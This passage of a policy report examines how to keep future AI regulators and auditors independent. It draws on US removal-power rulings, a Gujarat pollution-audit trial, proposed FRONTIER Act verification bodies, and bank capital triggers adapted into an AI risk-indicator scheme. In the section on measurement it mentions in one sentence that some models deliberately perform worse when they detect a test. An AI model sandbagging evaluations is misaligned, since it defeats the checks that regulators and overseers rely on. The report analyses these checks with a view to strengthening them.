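Dodd-Frank included a second safeguard. The director served a five-year term, and the president could dismiss him or her only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance", so a new president who disliked the bureau's work would have had to wait for the term to end.

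The Supreme Court ended the director's protection from dismissal without cause in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), a case brought by a law firm that the bureau was investigating. It held by five votes to four that Congress could not give so much executive power to one person whom the president could not dismiss at will. Chief Justice John Roberts added that the bureau's independent funding made the problem worse, because the president could not influence the bureau through its budget either. The four dissenters thought the Constitution left such choices to Congress and the president who signs the law.

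The rest of Dodd-Frank remained in force, including the clause that lets the director decide how much money to request. Congress had given that power to a director whom the president could remove only for cause. After *Seila Law*, the president could replace the director at will with someone willing to request no money.

*Seila Law* left open the possibility of running a regulator through a commission, whose members Congress could protect from dismissal under a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. The court overruled that precedent on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had fired. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the six-to-three majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president,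 who must therefore be able to remove the people who use it. Writing binding rules, deciding cases within the agency and suing companies in the government's name all count as executive power.

The three dissenters replied that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. On the same day, the court had upheld protection from removal for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", and the dissenters asked why the Fed should be different.

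A new federal AI regulator would almost certainly write rules or bring cases, so the president could probably dismiss its leaders at any time. Placing the regulator inside the Federal Reserve is unlikely to help, because the consumer bureau is formally part of the Federal Reserve System and its director still lost protection from dismissal. States are in a different position because *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution. California could still protect members of its privacy board from dismissal, subject to its own constitution.

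Congress has other options, according to the Congressional Research Service. It can require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present, or more than a simple majority for important decisions. If a five-member AI commission had three members from the president's party and needed four votes to relax a safety rule, those three would have to persuade at least one of the other two.

However, the president could dismiss those two and leave their seats empty. The commission would then have too few members to relax or strengthen the rule. If developers needed the commission's approval before releasing a model, the vacancies would leave them waiting, and they would have a reason to want the seats filled. If they could release a model unless the commission objected, they would benefit from the vacancies.

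### Free of the budget vote, free of voters?

Critics say the bureau's funding weakens democratic control. A hostile majority in one house of Congress can often force a cut in an ordinary agency's budget by refusing to approve more. The consumer bureau keeps its funding unless both houses pass a law to stop it and the president signs that law or Congress overrides a veto. Electing a House majority opposed to the bureau may therefore not change its budget. Vought made a related complaint to Congress in July 2026, when he said he had found the agency "weaponized" and called for structural reform (Orrick InfoBytes' *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026)).

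Defenders reply that an elected Congress chose this arrangement and can change it, as it did in 2025. Congress can also repeal the bureau's rules, and the director must report to it twice a year. The other main banking regulators don't depend on appropriations either. Stigler's point about oil quotas applies to the yearly vote too, since regulated companies follow an agency's budget much more closely than voters do.

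The objection was strongest before 2020, when a new president could be left with a predecessor's director for years and neither the president nor the yearly budget could do much about it. It is weaker now that the president can replace the director on the first day in office. Since 2025 the bureau has responded very quickly to an election, while the law an earlier Congress passed has had less effect on what it does.

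A future statute could reduce the director's power over the money by fixing the amount and requiring the Federal Reserve, or another payer, to transfer it automatically. Under such a statute, Vought's request for $0 would have had no effect. But he could still have told the staff to stop work, and someone would still have had to sue to reverse that order.

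## Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat and the auditors proposed for AI

Drug, banking and nuclear regulators inspect companies with their own staff. Many other laws leave inspection to private auditors, and usually the company chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who reports too many problems may then lose the customer. Congress is considering bills that would have private auditors check the largest AI developers, and the White House has got several of them to promise to hire auditors by the end of 2026. A randomized trial of pollution audits in India measured how much the reports were distorted when the company chose and paid the auditor, and what changed when someone else did.

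### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat is a heavily industrial state in western India. In 1996 a court ordered an audit system for factories there with a high potential to pollute. Every year each plant hired a private firm to measure its emissions, and the firm's report went to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The board could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

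*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year trial of a different system, covering 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that funds evaluations of development programs, 233 of the plants entered the new system, while the rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

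Under the new system, researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent technical agency then revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

The ordinary system was largely corrupt. Auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually above it, and they apparently never took some of the readings they reported. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did.

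Under the ordinary system, about 30 percent of readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut that rate by about 80 percent, to around 6 percent. Once auditors reported more accurately, plants also reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

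Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. They reported more truthfully on the plants that researchers had assigned to them than on the plants that had hired them, so the difference came from the terms of the job and not from random assignment giving these plants more honest auditors.

In a companion experiment on an overlapping group of plants, the same researchers had the board's own staff make many more inspections, but average pollution hardly changed. The board had already been sending inspectors to the plants it suspected most, and the extra visits mostly found smaller violations that it rarely punished. More inspection alone therefore does not explain the effect of the audit reform.

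### What the trial cannot separate

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so we can't tell from the trial how much each part contributed. The parts may depend on one another. Suppose an honest report would cost an auditor a contract worth 2 million dollars in profit, and a false report has a one in ten chance of being exposed. The auditor is then better off being honest only if exposure would cost more than 20 million dollars. With random assignment, the plant can't withhold the next contract, so the auditor loses no money by being honest, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

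Random assignment does little to stop auditors from saving money by not measuring anything, even when they have nothing to fear from the plant. Repeat measurements make skipping the work risky. The higher fee probably mattered too, because plants had often paid less than careful measurement costs. A legislature that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller improvement, or none.

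The experiment also lasted only two years. Given more time, plants and auditors might have found new ways to collude, such as bribery. A permanent system would depend on officials, rather than visiting economists, to ensure that the repeat measurements were done honestly.

The board adopted random assignment in 2015, and India's environment ministry included it in national audit rules in 2025. Neither reform had a control group, so it is hard to know whether the permanent versions work as well as the trial did. The trial also doesn't show whether random assignment can survive lobbying, because it ran with the regulator's cooperation and nobody had to defend it against repeal.

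### Private regulators that compete

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a much larger role for private inspectors in AI. In what they call a regulatory market, the government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of some kind of accident, and licenses private regulators to achieve those results. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators. The regulators work out the detailed methods and compete to find better and cheaper ones.

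Under Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, developers can choose whether to join a licensed private body. Those that join gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If the body does its job badly, the government can revoke its license, and its members lose that protection.

The proposals address regulatory capture. Industry can concentrate its lobbying on a single agency, whereas a private regulator that gives in to its customers risks losing its license to competitors. The government also needs less technical knowledge, since it judges results instead of writing detailed rules. This would help with the problem McCarty raised about finance, where regulators rely on industry for information.

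One objection to private regulators is that they will compete to please the companies that choose them. Credit rating agencies had this incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006. More competition seems to have made ratings worse. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as the agency Fitch won business from the two market leaders, the leaders' ratings of corporate bonds became more generous and predicted defaults less well. Other changes in the bond market could explain part of that, but a regulatory market would need competition to have the opposite effect.

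The private regulators that Hadfield, Clark and Ball propose would have to satisfy a government licensor as well as their customers. That difference matters only if the licensor can tell good work from bad in time. A pollution reading can be checked within weeks, but the worst mortgage ratings took a year or two to fail, and a bad judgment about catastrophic AI risk might become apparent only once the catastrophe happens.

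The threat to revoke a license is also weak if there are few licensed bodies. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its work for the energy company Enron, leaving four large firms to audit most big public companies. When one of the four, KPMG, admitted to tax fraud in 2005, prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of reducing the number to three.

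### Auditors in the July 2026 FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, combines conventional auditing with a version of the regulatory market. It requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the company has followed its published safety framework. A developer is large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

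Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. It would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. The annual auditor could approve a company that faithfully followed a poor framework, but the verification organization would be supposed to object to the framework itself.

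The developer chooses both its annual auditor and its verification organization. The bill forbids a developer to hire an annual auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, or to make the auditor's pay depend on the results. Its section on verification organizations has no such rule about pay, although their judgments matter more. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules on their licensing, conflicts of interest and funding. It could add a rule about pay then, but AI companies would have a chance to argue against it.

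A ban on paying auditors for good results also leaves a larger problem, because a developer can pay the same fee whatever the report says and still replace the auditor the next year if it dislikes the findings.

| | Ordinary system in Gujarat | New system in the trial | Verification organizations in the July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The plant | Random draw | The developer, from a licensed list |
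| Who pays | The plant | Central pool | No rule, so presumably the developer |
| Fee | Negotiated | Fixed in advance | No rule |
| Repeat checks | None as a routine | Random sample | When the Commerce Department orders one |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Bonus in the second year | None, but bad work can cost the license |

The bill most resembles the trial in its provision for repeat checks. The department's under secretary for AI security may order a further assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. In Gujarat, though, auditors knew that a random sample of their readings would be checked regardless of who their customers were. Under the bill, an official decides whether to order each check and can come under pressure not to, and the bill doesn't require a different organization to do the check.

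Other clauses would make it harder to hide bad news. A verification organization must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over the findings before officials see them. It must also report within seven days if it decides an earlier favorable finding no longer holds.

The department must revoke an organization's license if models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, unless the organization had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This rule gives organizations a reason to put their doubts in writing, and is probably the bill's best substitute for the accuracy bonus. But it works only if someone discovers the failure. The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* says mitigation must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its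 catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a model meets that standard, so a lenient assessment would be easy to defend.

The strictest deadline requires a verification organization to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours if it determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary may then suspend the model's development or use. This resembles a statutory trigger, but it depends on a private firm's judgment. An organization that called the risk serious but not yet imminent would not have to refer it.

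That judgment could cost an organization half its revenue if it had two customers of equal size and its referral drove one away. Very few companies meet the bill's threshold for a very large developer, so the customer would be hard to replace.

The bill also shields licensed organizations from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed. The exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is defensible, since a firm that risked bankruptcy over one mistake might never enter the business. But a merely careless organization would have little to fear from the courts, and because its customers would be free to leave, licensing would have to be the main safeguard of its honesty.

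The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report to lawmakers each year on how many verification organizations there were, whether they had enough capacity, and how independent of the AI industry they had remained. It could recommend changes to the law, but neither Congress nor the department would have to adopt them.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. Accounting is only a partial model, because after Enron Congress still let public companies hire their own auditors, though it gave the task to independent directors on the company's board. Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which uses fees from public companies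 to re-examine a sample of the large accounting firms' audits every year. An AI law could adopt the yearly re-examination without changing who hires the auditor.

OpenAI supports the plan for outside audits, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. A company may want audits because it expects to pass them, because they would burden its rivals, or because it thinks them necessary, so OpenAI's support is little evidence of whether the audits would be strict. It would be more informative to know whether OpenAI would still support the audits if it couldn't choose the auditor.

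### The later bills

By December, Representative Lori Trahan had introduced a revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Both rely on independent verification organizations, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Its comparison of the bills doesn't cover who would select or pay these organizations, so it's unclear whether the weaknesses of the July text remain.

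The answer matters most for the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. If that approval depended on a report from an organization the developer had picked, a lenient report would be worth a lot of money to the developer.

A third bill, the SAFE AI Act, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Developers would no longer control whether their auditors got another contract. But the arrangement would have the risks of a government agency, including budget cuts and superiors who ignore the evaluators, as happened to the examiners at Washington Mutual.

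### The White House deadline

In late September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House that included independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but the government announced no way to enforce it.

After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced deadlines for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same day, they are to form internal safety teams and announce how they will introduce technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board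 committee review their compliance.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Each company hires its own auditor, as plants did under the ordinary system in Gujarat, but those plants were legally required to undergo an audit.

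### Adapting the trial to AI

A law could combine the trial's design with user fees like those for drug review. Each very large developer would pay a fixed fee to the Commerce Department, which would randomly assign the developer a licensed verification organization and pay that organization. The July bill already lets the department charge large developers for the cost of keeping a register of them, so collecting a second fee would require little new administration.

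Random assignment would be harder with a handful of AI developers than with hundreds of factories. If there were three auditors and six developers, each auditor would know it would probably be assigned the same developers again, and might hope to do other work for one of them. The law would have to ban that work too. Each reassignment would also give another auditor access to a developer's secrets, including details that could help someone steal a model. Assigning auditors for several years at a time would limit this exposure, but would give them longer to grow close to the developer.

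Measurement is the harder problem. In Gujarat, a second team could take a reading from the same chimney and compare it with the auditor's. Some AI tests come close to this, such as counting how often a model gives dangerous help when testers try a fixed set of methods to defeat its safeguards. A second organization could repeat the test on the same version of the model, and the department could pay assessors a bonus if the results closely agree. For broader judgments about whether a company's precautions are adequate, the same bonus might just lead assessors to guess what the next assessor will write.

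A state might be able to take the choice of auditor away from AI developers before Congress does. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk audits. But none of the three bills before Congress in December overrides stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. If one of them passed in that form, a state could still make this change.

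## Bank capital triggers: replacing a regulator's judgment with fixed thresholds

An honest audit does little good if the regulator delays acting on it. In the 1980s US regulators knew that hundreds of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were insolvent but let them stay open. In response, Congress passed a law in 1991 requiring regulators to act once a bank's capital falls below certain thresholds. The thresholds are still in force, and some are now stricter, but banks have often crossed them too late for regulators to prevent large losses.

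### Why regulators waited

Thrifts made long, fixed-rate home loans with money that depositors could withdraw at short notice. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their loans earned. Closing them all would have emptied the fund that insured their deposits, so their regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, gave them time. It lowered their minimum capital (what they owned minus what they owed) from 5 percent to 3 percent and let them record some losses gradually over many years.

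Waiting was expensive because the owners of an insolvent thrift have nothing left to lose, which gives them a reason to take bad risks. Suppose a thrift owes depositors $100 million, has assets worth $95 million, and makes an investment with an equal chance of gaining $15 million or losing $25 million. The investment loses $5 million on average, but if it succeeds, the owners have a thrift worth $10 million, and if it fails, the insurance fund's loss grows from $5 million to $30 million. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023), 1,020 thrifts failed between 1980 and 1990, at an estimated cost of about $100 billion to the fund, which did not survive.

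The best-known case was Charles Keating's Lincoln Savings and Loan in California. Keating had raised about $1.3 million for the campaigns and causes of five senators. In April 1987 all five met the San Francisco regulators examining Lincoln and pressed them about its treatment. The next month, the examiners recommended seizing Lincoln. Officials in Washington later took the case away from them, and the board did not seize the thrift until April 1989. Its failure cost taxpayers more than $2 billion.

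The delay had causes other than the meeting. The board soon had a new chairman, who distrusted the San Francisco office. Thrift lobbyists had also helped persuade Congress to put less money into the insurance fund than the administration requested, and without money the board could not afford to close many thrifts. A trigger alone would not have solved the funding problem.

### How the triggers work

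The 1991 law calls its system "prompt corrective action." It appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, which directs regulators to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term cost to the deposit insurance fund. The system sorts banks into five categories by their capital. The ratios below come from *Capital measures and capital category definitions* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

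| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Same, with limits on deposits raised through brokers |
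| Undercapitalized | Under 8% | Under 6% | Under 4.5% | Under 4% | A plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days; limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6% | Under 4% | Under 3% | Under 3% | At least one further measure, normally including a sale of shares or a merger; no executive bonuses without approval |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | | Closure within 90 days, unless two agencies agree on something better |

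The first three ratios divide capital by assets weighted for risk, so a government bond counts for less than a business loan. They differ in how strictly they define capital, and the strictest is common equity tier 1, which is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. The leverage ratio compares capital with all assets, regardless of risk. A bank that misses any one ratio falls into a lower category. Tangible equity leaves out items such as goodwill that a bank could not sell to repay creditors.

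Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets and $60 million in capital, all of it tangible equity, and is judged only by its leverage ratio. At 6 percent, it is well capitalized. It then loses $15 million on bad loans, leaving $45 million of capital against $985 million of assets. Its ratio is now 4.6 percent, which makes it only adequately capitalized. Another $10 million loss lowers the ratio to 3.6 percent, and the bank has to submit a plan and generally stop growing. A third loss, also of $10 million, lowers it to 2.6 percent, and the regulator will normally make the bank sell shares or merge. A final loss of $7 million leaves $18 million of capital against $958 million of assets, or 1.9 percent, and the 90 days begin. By then the bank has lost only 4.2 percent of its original assets, and on paper it could still repay everyone.

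Regulators keep some choice at this last stage, but the law makes delay difficult. A regulator can try something other than closure only if it documents its reasons and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures the deposits, agrees. That decision expires after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. The regulator must close the bank if its capital is still critically low, on average, in the quarter that begins 270 days after it fell below the threshold. The only exception is for a bank that meets several tests of recovery and that the heads of both agencies certify as viable. After a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, an inspector general must also investigate how the regulator supervised the bank.

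Before 1991, an official could let a failing thrift stay open by doing nothing. Under the triggers, an official needs a written reason and a second agency's consent to do nothing, and one who closes a bank can tell a senator who objects that the law requires it. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reports that, according to regulators, the triggers helped state officials close banks "often in the face of significant pressure to forbear". This is the regulators' own account, and nobody has measured how many closures lobbying would have delayed without the triggers.

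### The first real test

The early record looked excellent. The number of undercapitalized banks and thrifts fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, and no bank or thrift failed between June 2004 and January 2007. GAO pointed out in 2007 that a strong economy was partly responsible.

Researchers had seen in the 1990s that the thresholds could fail to flag a troubled bank in time. One study found that examiners were likely to know about a bank's problems before its capital fell far enough to set off a trigger. Another applied the thresholds to 1984 through 1989, before the law existed, and found that most banks at serious risk of failing would not have counted as undercapitalized.

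The financial crisis confirmed this. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories, and 270 of them failed. Each failure cost the insurance fund money, and the median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. For the bank in the example above, that would be about $265 million, even though its books still showed assets worth $18 million more than its debts. Of the 299 banks that did not fail, only 30 were open and out of trouble at the end of the period.

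Another 25 banks failed without setting off the triggers, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After allowing for differences in the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the triggers had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this comparison covers only banks that failed. FDIC officials said banks often kept extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and any that survived because of it are left out. The comparison also can't show what would have happened without the law, when regulators might have left the same banks open for years.

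Regulators also often acted late when they were free to use their own judgment. GAO found that 82.5 percent of 252 failed banks had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, typically for 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action, apart from the triggers, until their last 180 days. Regulators knew about the problems early, but the triggers didn't require them to act until late. This supports attaching triggers to the early warnings rather than returning to discretion.

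### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank was the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States when it failed on March 10, 2023. Technology start-ups and their investors had deposited large sums there, and the bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. By the end of that year, the bank's losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity exceeded $15 billion, or 89 percent of its common equity tier 1 capital, according to GAO.

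The capital rules ignored those losses as long as the bank kept the bonds. The bank had also opted to leave out gains and losses on a second group of bonds, which it was prepared to sell. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023) notes that the bank qualified as well capitalized in 2022.

On March 8 the bank announced that it had sold about $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. The next day its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, nearly three times its capital. More than 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to hurry. California's banking regulator closed the bank the following morning. It went from the top capital category to closure without passing through the categories between. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023),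 an investigation required by the 1991 law, puts the loss to the insurance fund at about $16.1 billion.

Examiners noted the bank's concentrated deposits as early as 2018. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes an internal report from June 2022 that listed the bank's parent company among those with the highest unrealized losses relative to capital. But examiners did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022, and they were still preparing an enforcement action when it failed. In 2024 GAO found that the Federal Reserve's procedures for moving from a concern to an enforcement action were often unclear. A trigger tied to unrealized losses might have forced a decision nine months before the run.

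### Earlier triggers and more of them

Capital is a late sign of trouble because borrowers stop paying before a bank records the loss. Banks can also influence the capital they report, since they have some say over when they recognize a loss and how they classify a bond. One fix is to add triggers based on earlier signs.

GAO tested several such signs. In early 2007, nonperforming loans, mostly loans whose borrowers had fallen behind, were 1.29 percent of assets at banks that later failed and 0.64 percent at healthy ones. A year later the figures were 4.54 and 1.25 percent. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and 23 of the 29 specialists it surveyed wanted the system changed. The regulators considered triggers based on measures other than capital but had added none by 2023.

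An earlier trigger also catches more healthy firms. Suppose 30 of 1,000 banks will fail within a year, and a warning sign flags 80 percent of those but also 10 percent of the healthy ones. It flags 24 banks that will fail and 97 that won't, so about four-fifths of the flagged banks are healthy. Closing them all would be absurd, but stopping their dividends or rapid growth for a few months might be acceptable. Early triggers should therefore lead to mild, reversible measures, and a regulator should need stronger evidence to close a firm.

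Using several measures also makes the requirements harder for banks to game, because a step that improves one ratio may not improve another. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* describes the leverage ratio as this kind of backstop. Before the 2008 crisis, risk-weighted rules had given banks a reason to prefer mortgage securities to other assets with the same risk weight, and those securities then had unexpectedly large losses in the crisis.

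Triggers have drawbacks even when the measure is good. A bank has to rebuild capital during a recession, just when borrowers most need loans. A threshold can also stay in force after the science or economics behind it has changed, which was the main complaint about a flat ban on cancer-causing food additives. And regulators may treat every firm above the threshold as safe. The 1991 law let them demand safety plans from banks whose capital was still adequate, but GAO found that they made limited use of this power.

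### Did lobbying move to the definition of capital?

To a large extent it did. The statute fixes only one of the ratios, the 2 percent minimum for the critical threshold. Regulators set the others and decide what counts as capital. The most visible ratios have held up well. Since 2011 regulators have raised the tier 1 ratio for a well-capitalized bank from 6 to 8 percent and added the common equity ratio. Banks have had more success lobbying on the less visible rules.

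In 2012 regulators proposed that every bank's capital reflect gains and losses on bonds it might sell. Banks objected that their capital would then swing with interest rates, and the final rule of 2013 let all but the largest opt out, an option Silicon Valley Bank used. The objection has some merit, since a bank that keeps a sound bond until it matures gets its money back. But if depositors withdraw their money before then, the bank may have to sell the bond at a loss.

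Companies can also lobby over who has to comply. In 2015 Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress to raise the $50 billion asset threshold at which banks faced stricter supervision. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018, though regulators could still apply some of the rules to banks above $100 billion. The main rules on keeping enough cash and easily sold assets had a separate threshold based on short-term funding. The bank's parent company did not cross that threshold until December 2022, according to the Federal Reserve, and the bank failed before the parent had to comply.

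After Silicon Valley Bank failed, regulators proposed in 2023 that all banks with more than $100 billion in assets include in their capital calculations the kind of losses that it had chosen to leave out. Bloomberg Law's *Fed, FDIC, OCC propose changing some capital accounting measures* reported that the proposal did not change the treatment of bonds that banks intend to hold to maturity, where most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses had been. The proposal was part of a larger package that would have raised big banks' capital requirements, and the industry fought the package with lobbying and television advertising. Regulators had not adopted the package when the administration changed in January 2025.

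In November 2025 regulators loosened a definition in the trigger system. Banks owned by the eight largest US banking groups had needed a supplementary leverage ratio of 6 percent to count as well capitalized. This ratio also includes some commitments that don't appear on a bank's balance sheet. The new rule took effect in April 2026 and replaced that condition with a smaller buffer outside the five categories. Regulators estimated that it cut the capital these banks must hold by more than $200 billion, although the requirement for their parent companies fell by less than 2 percent.

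Large banks had wanted this change for years, which shows a motive but not that they caused it. Regulators argued that the old ratio discouraged banks from holding safe government bonds, which is a real drawback of a measure that ignores risk. The scope of financial rules is also still changing. In March 2026, the council that selects nonbank financial companies for stricter supervision proposed undoing part of its 2023 guidance.

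Industry can use even accurate criticism to its advantage. In 2011, GAO reported that capital levels signaled a bank's trouble too late. American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels* reports that bankers cited this finding to support their view that regulators cared too much about capital. But GAO wanted more triggers, and most of the specialists it surveyed thought higher capital thresholds would help.

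### A proposal for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (July 2026) applies the banking approach to AI systems that developers use internally, often before release, and proposes three indicators.

Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the computation used in training by two factors between 0 and 1, for how autonomously the model can act and how many people and systems it can reach. Cumulative red-team hours count the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less weight for testers with less independence or access. The alignment robustness score, also between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

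The paper gives the example of a hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Multiplying that figure by the model's autonomy (0.70) and reach (0.15) gives a compute-at-risk of 3.15 × 10²⁵. However, the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the regulator uses the highest plausible values, 0.85 and 0.25. The result is 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the strictest tier. Developers that withhold information therefore risk being placed in a stricter tier.

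Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the model, but the company's own staff did 1,200 of them, and after weighting only 588 count toward the required 1,000. The model's robustness score is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. The developer must therefore isolate the model from most of the network, stop it from writing to software that other systems use, and give it no new users or tools until independent evaluators have examined it. These thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has tried the system yet.

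Two further features address the problem of slow indicators. If a model crosses a danger threshold announced in advance, controls would tighten at once, without waiting for those indicators. Requirements would also rise when capabilities across the industry are advancing quickly, and the paper proposes a public index to guide this decision. This second feature is much weaker than a statutory trigger, because the regulator would only have to explain its decision against the index and could still choose to do nothing.

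The paper lists seven ways the scheme could fail. Industry might capture the regulator, or the government might abuse the scheme to coerce developers. Compliance might cost more than small companies can afford, countries might adopt the rules unevenly, and strict rules might slow useful research or drive it underground. Developers might rush to pass a milestone before stricter controls apply. The most important failure, according to the paper, is that companies would improve their scores without reducing the danger. Its remedy comes from banking, where international standards limit how far a bank's own risk model can lower its capital requirements. An AI developer would likewise have to publish a score from a standard table beside its own, and outside auditors could check both.

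These remedies don't fully fix the indicators' weaknesses. The imaginary developer is 412 weighted hours short, and its own staff's hours count at 0.3, so it could close the gap with about 1,370 more hours of internal testing. Seventeen employees could do that in a little over two weeks. The paper suggests discounting repeated tests, which would help, but hours would still measure effort rather than what the testers found.

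A more serious problem is that the autonomy and reach factors are measured relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If a competitor built a system twice as autonomous as today's most autonomous one, the imaginary model's highest plausible autonomy would fall from 0.85 to 0.425 on a proportional scale. Its compute-at-risk would drop to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it would leave the strictest tier without having become any safer. The restraint would therefore loosen as the technology became more dangerous, even without lobbying.

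### What could take the place of capital

Accountants can check a bank's capital because the bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital. Capital also absorbs losses, so meeting the requirement makes a bank safer. No AI measure has both advantages. The paper acknowledges that its ratios and tiers could give false assurance, and that no equivalent of a central bank could step in after an AI disaster.

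Training computation is the easiest trigger to measure, and it can be measured before a model is finished. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, so over time a fixed threshold would miss dangerous models. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure the risk more directly, but some models deliberately perform worse when they detect a test. Serious incidents are the clearest evidence, but like a fall in bank capital, they appear late. The banking record suggests using all three: computation to require reporting and testing, test results to block a model's wider use, and incidents to suspend its use.

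Who does the measuring matters as much. Banks report their own figures, and examiners with access to the books check them. The paper proposes that developers report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation do the technical evaluation. Neither agency can currently require AI incident reports, and in 2025 the government shifted the center's focus toward standards and innovation. If developers ran the tests or hired the testers, the measurements could be distorted, as the factory readings in Gujarat were, and an automatic trigger would then act on false numbers.

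The most useful part of the 1991 law for AI may be how it handles delay. A statute could require a developer to stop expanding a model's use once it fails a specified test, unless two agencies give written reasons for an exception that expires after 90 days. The two agencies would have to be independent of each other. Both bodies in the paper's proposal belong to the Commerce Department, so a developer that had persuaded the secretary of commerce would probably get approval from both. The July FRONTIER Act mostly uses its thresholds, which are based on revenue and spending, to determine which companies have to comply.

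## A flat ban in food law: the Delaney clause, 1958 to 2025

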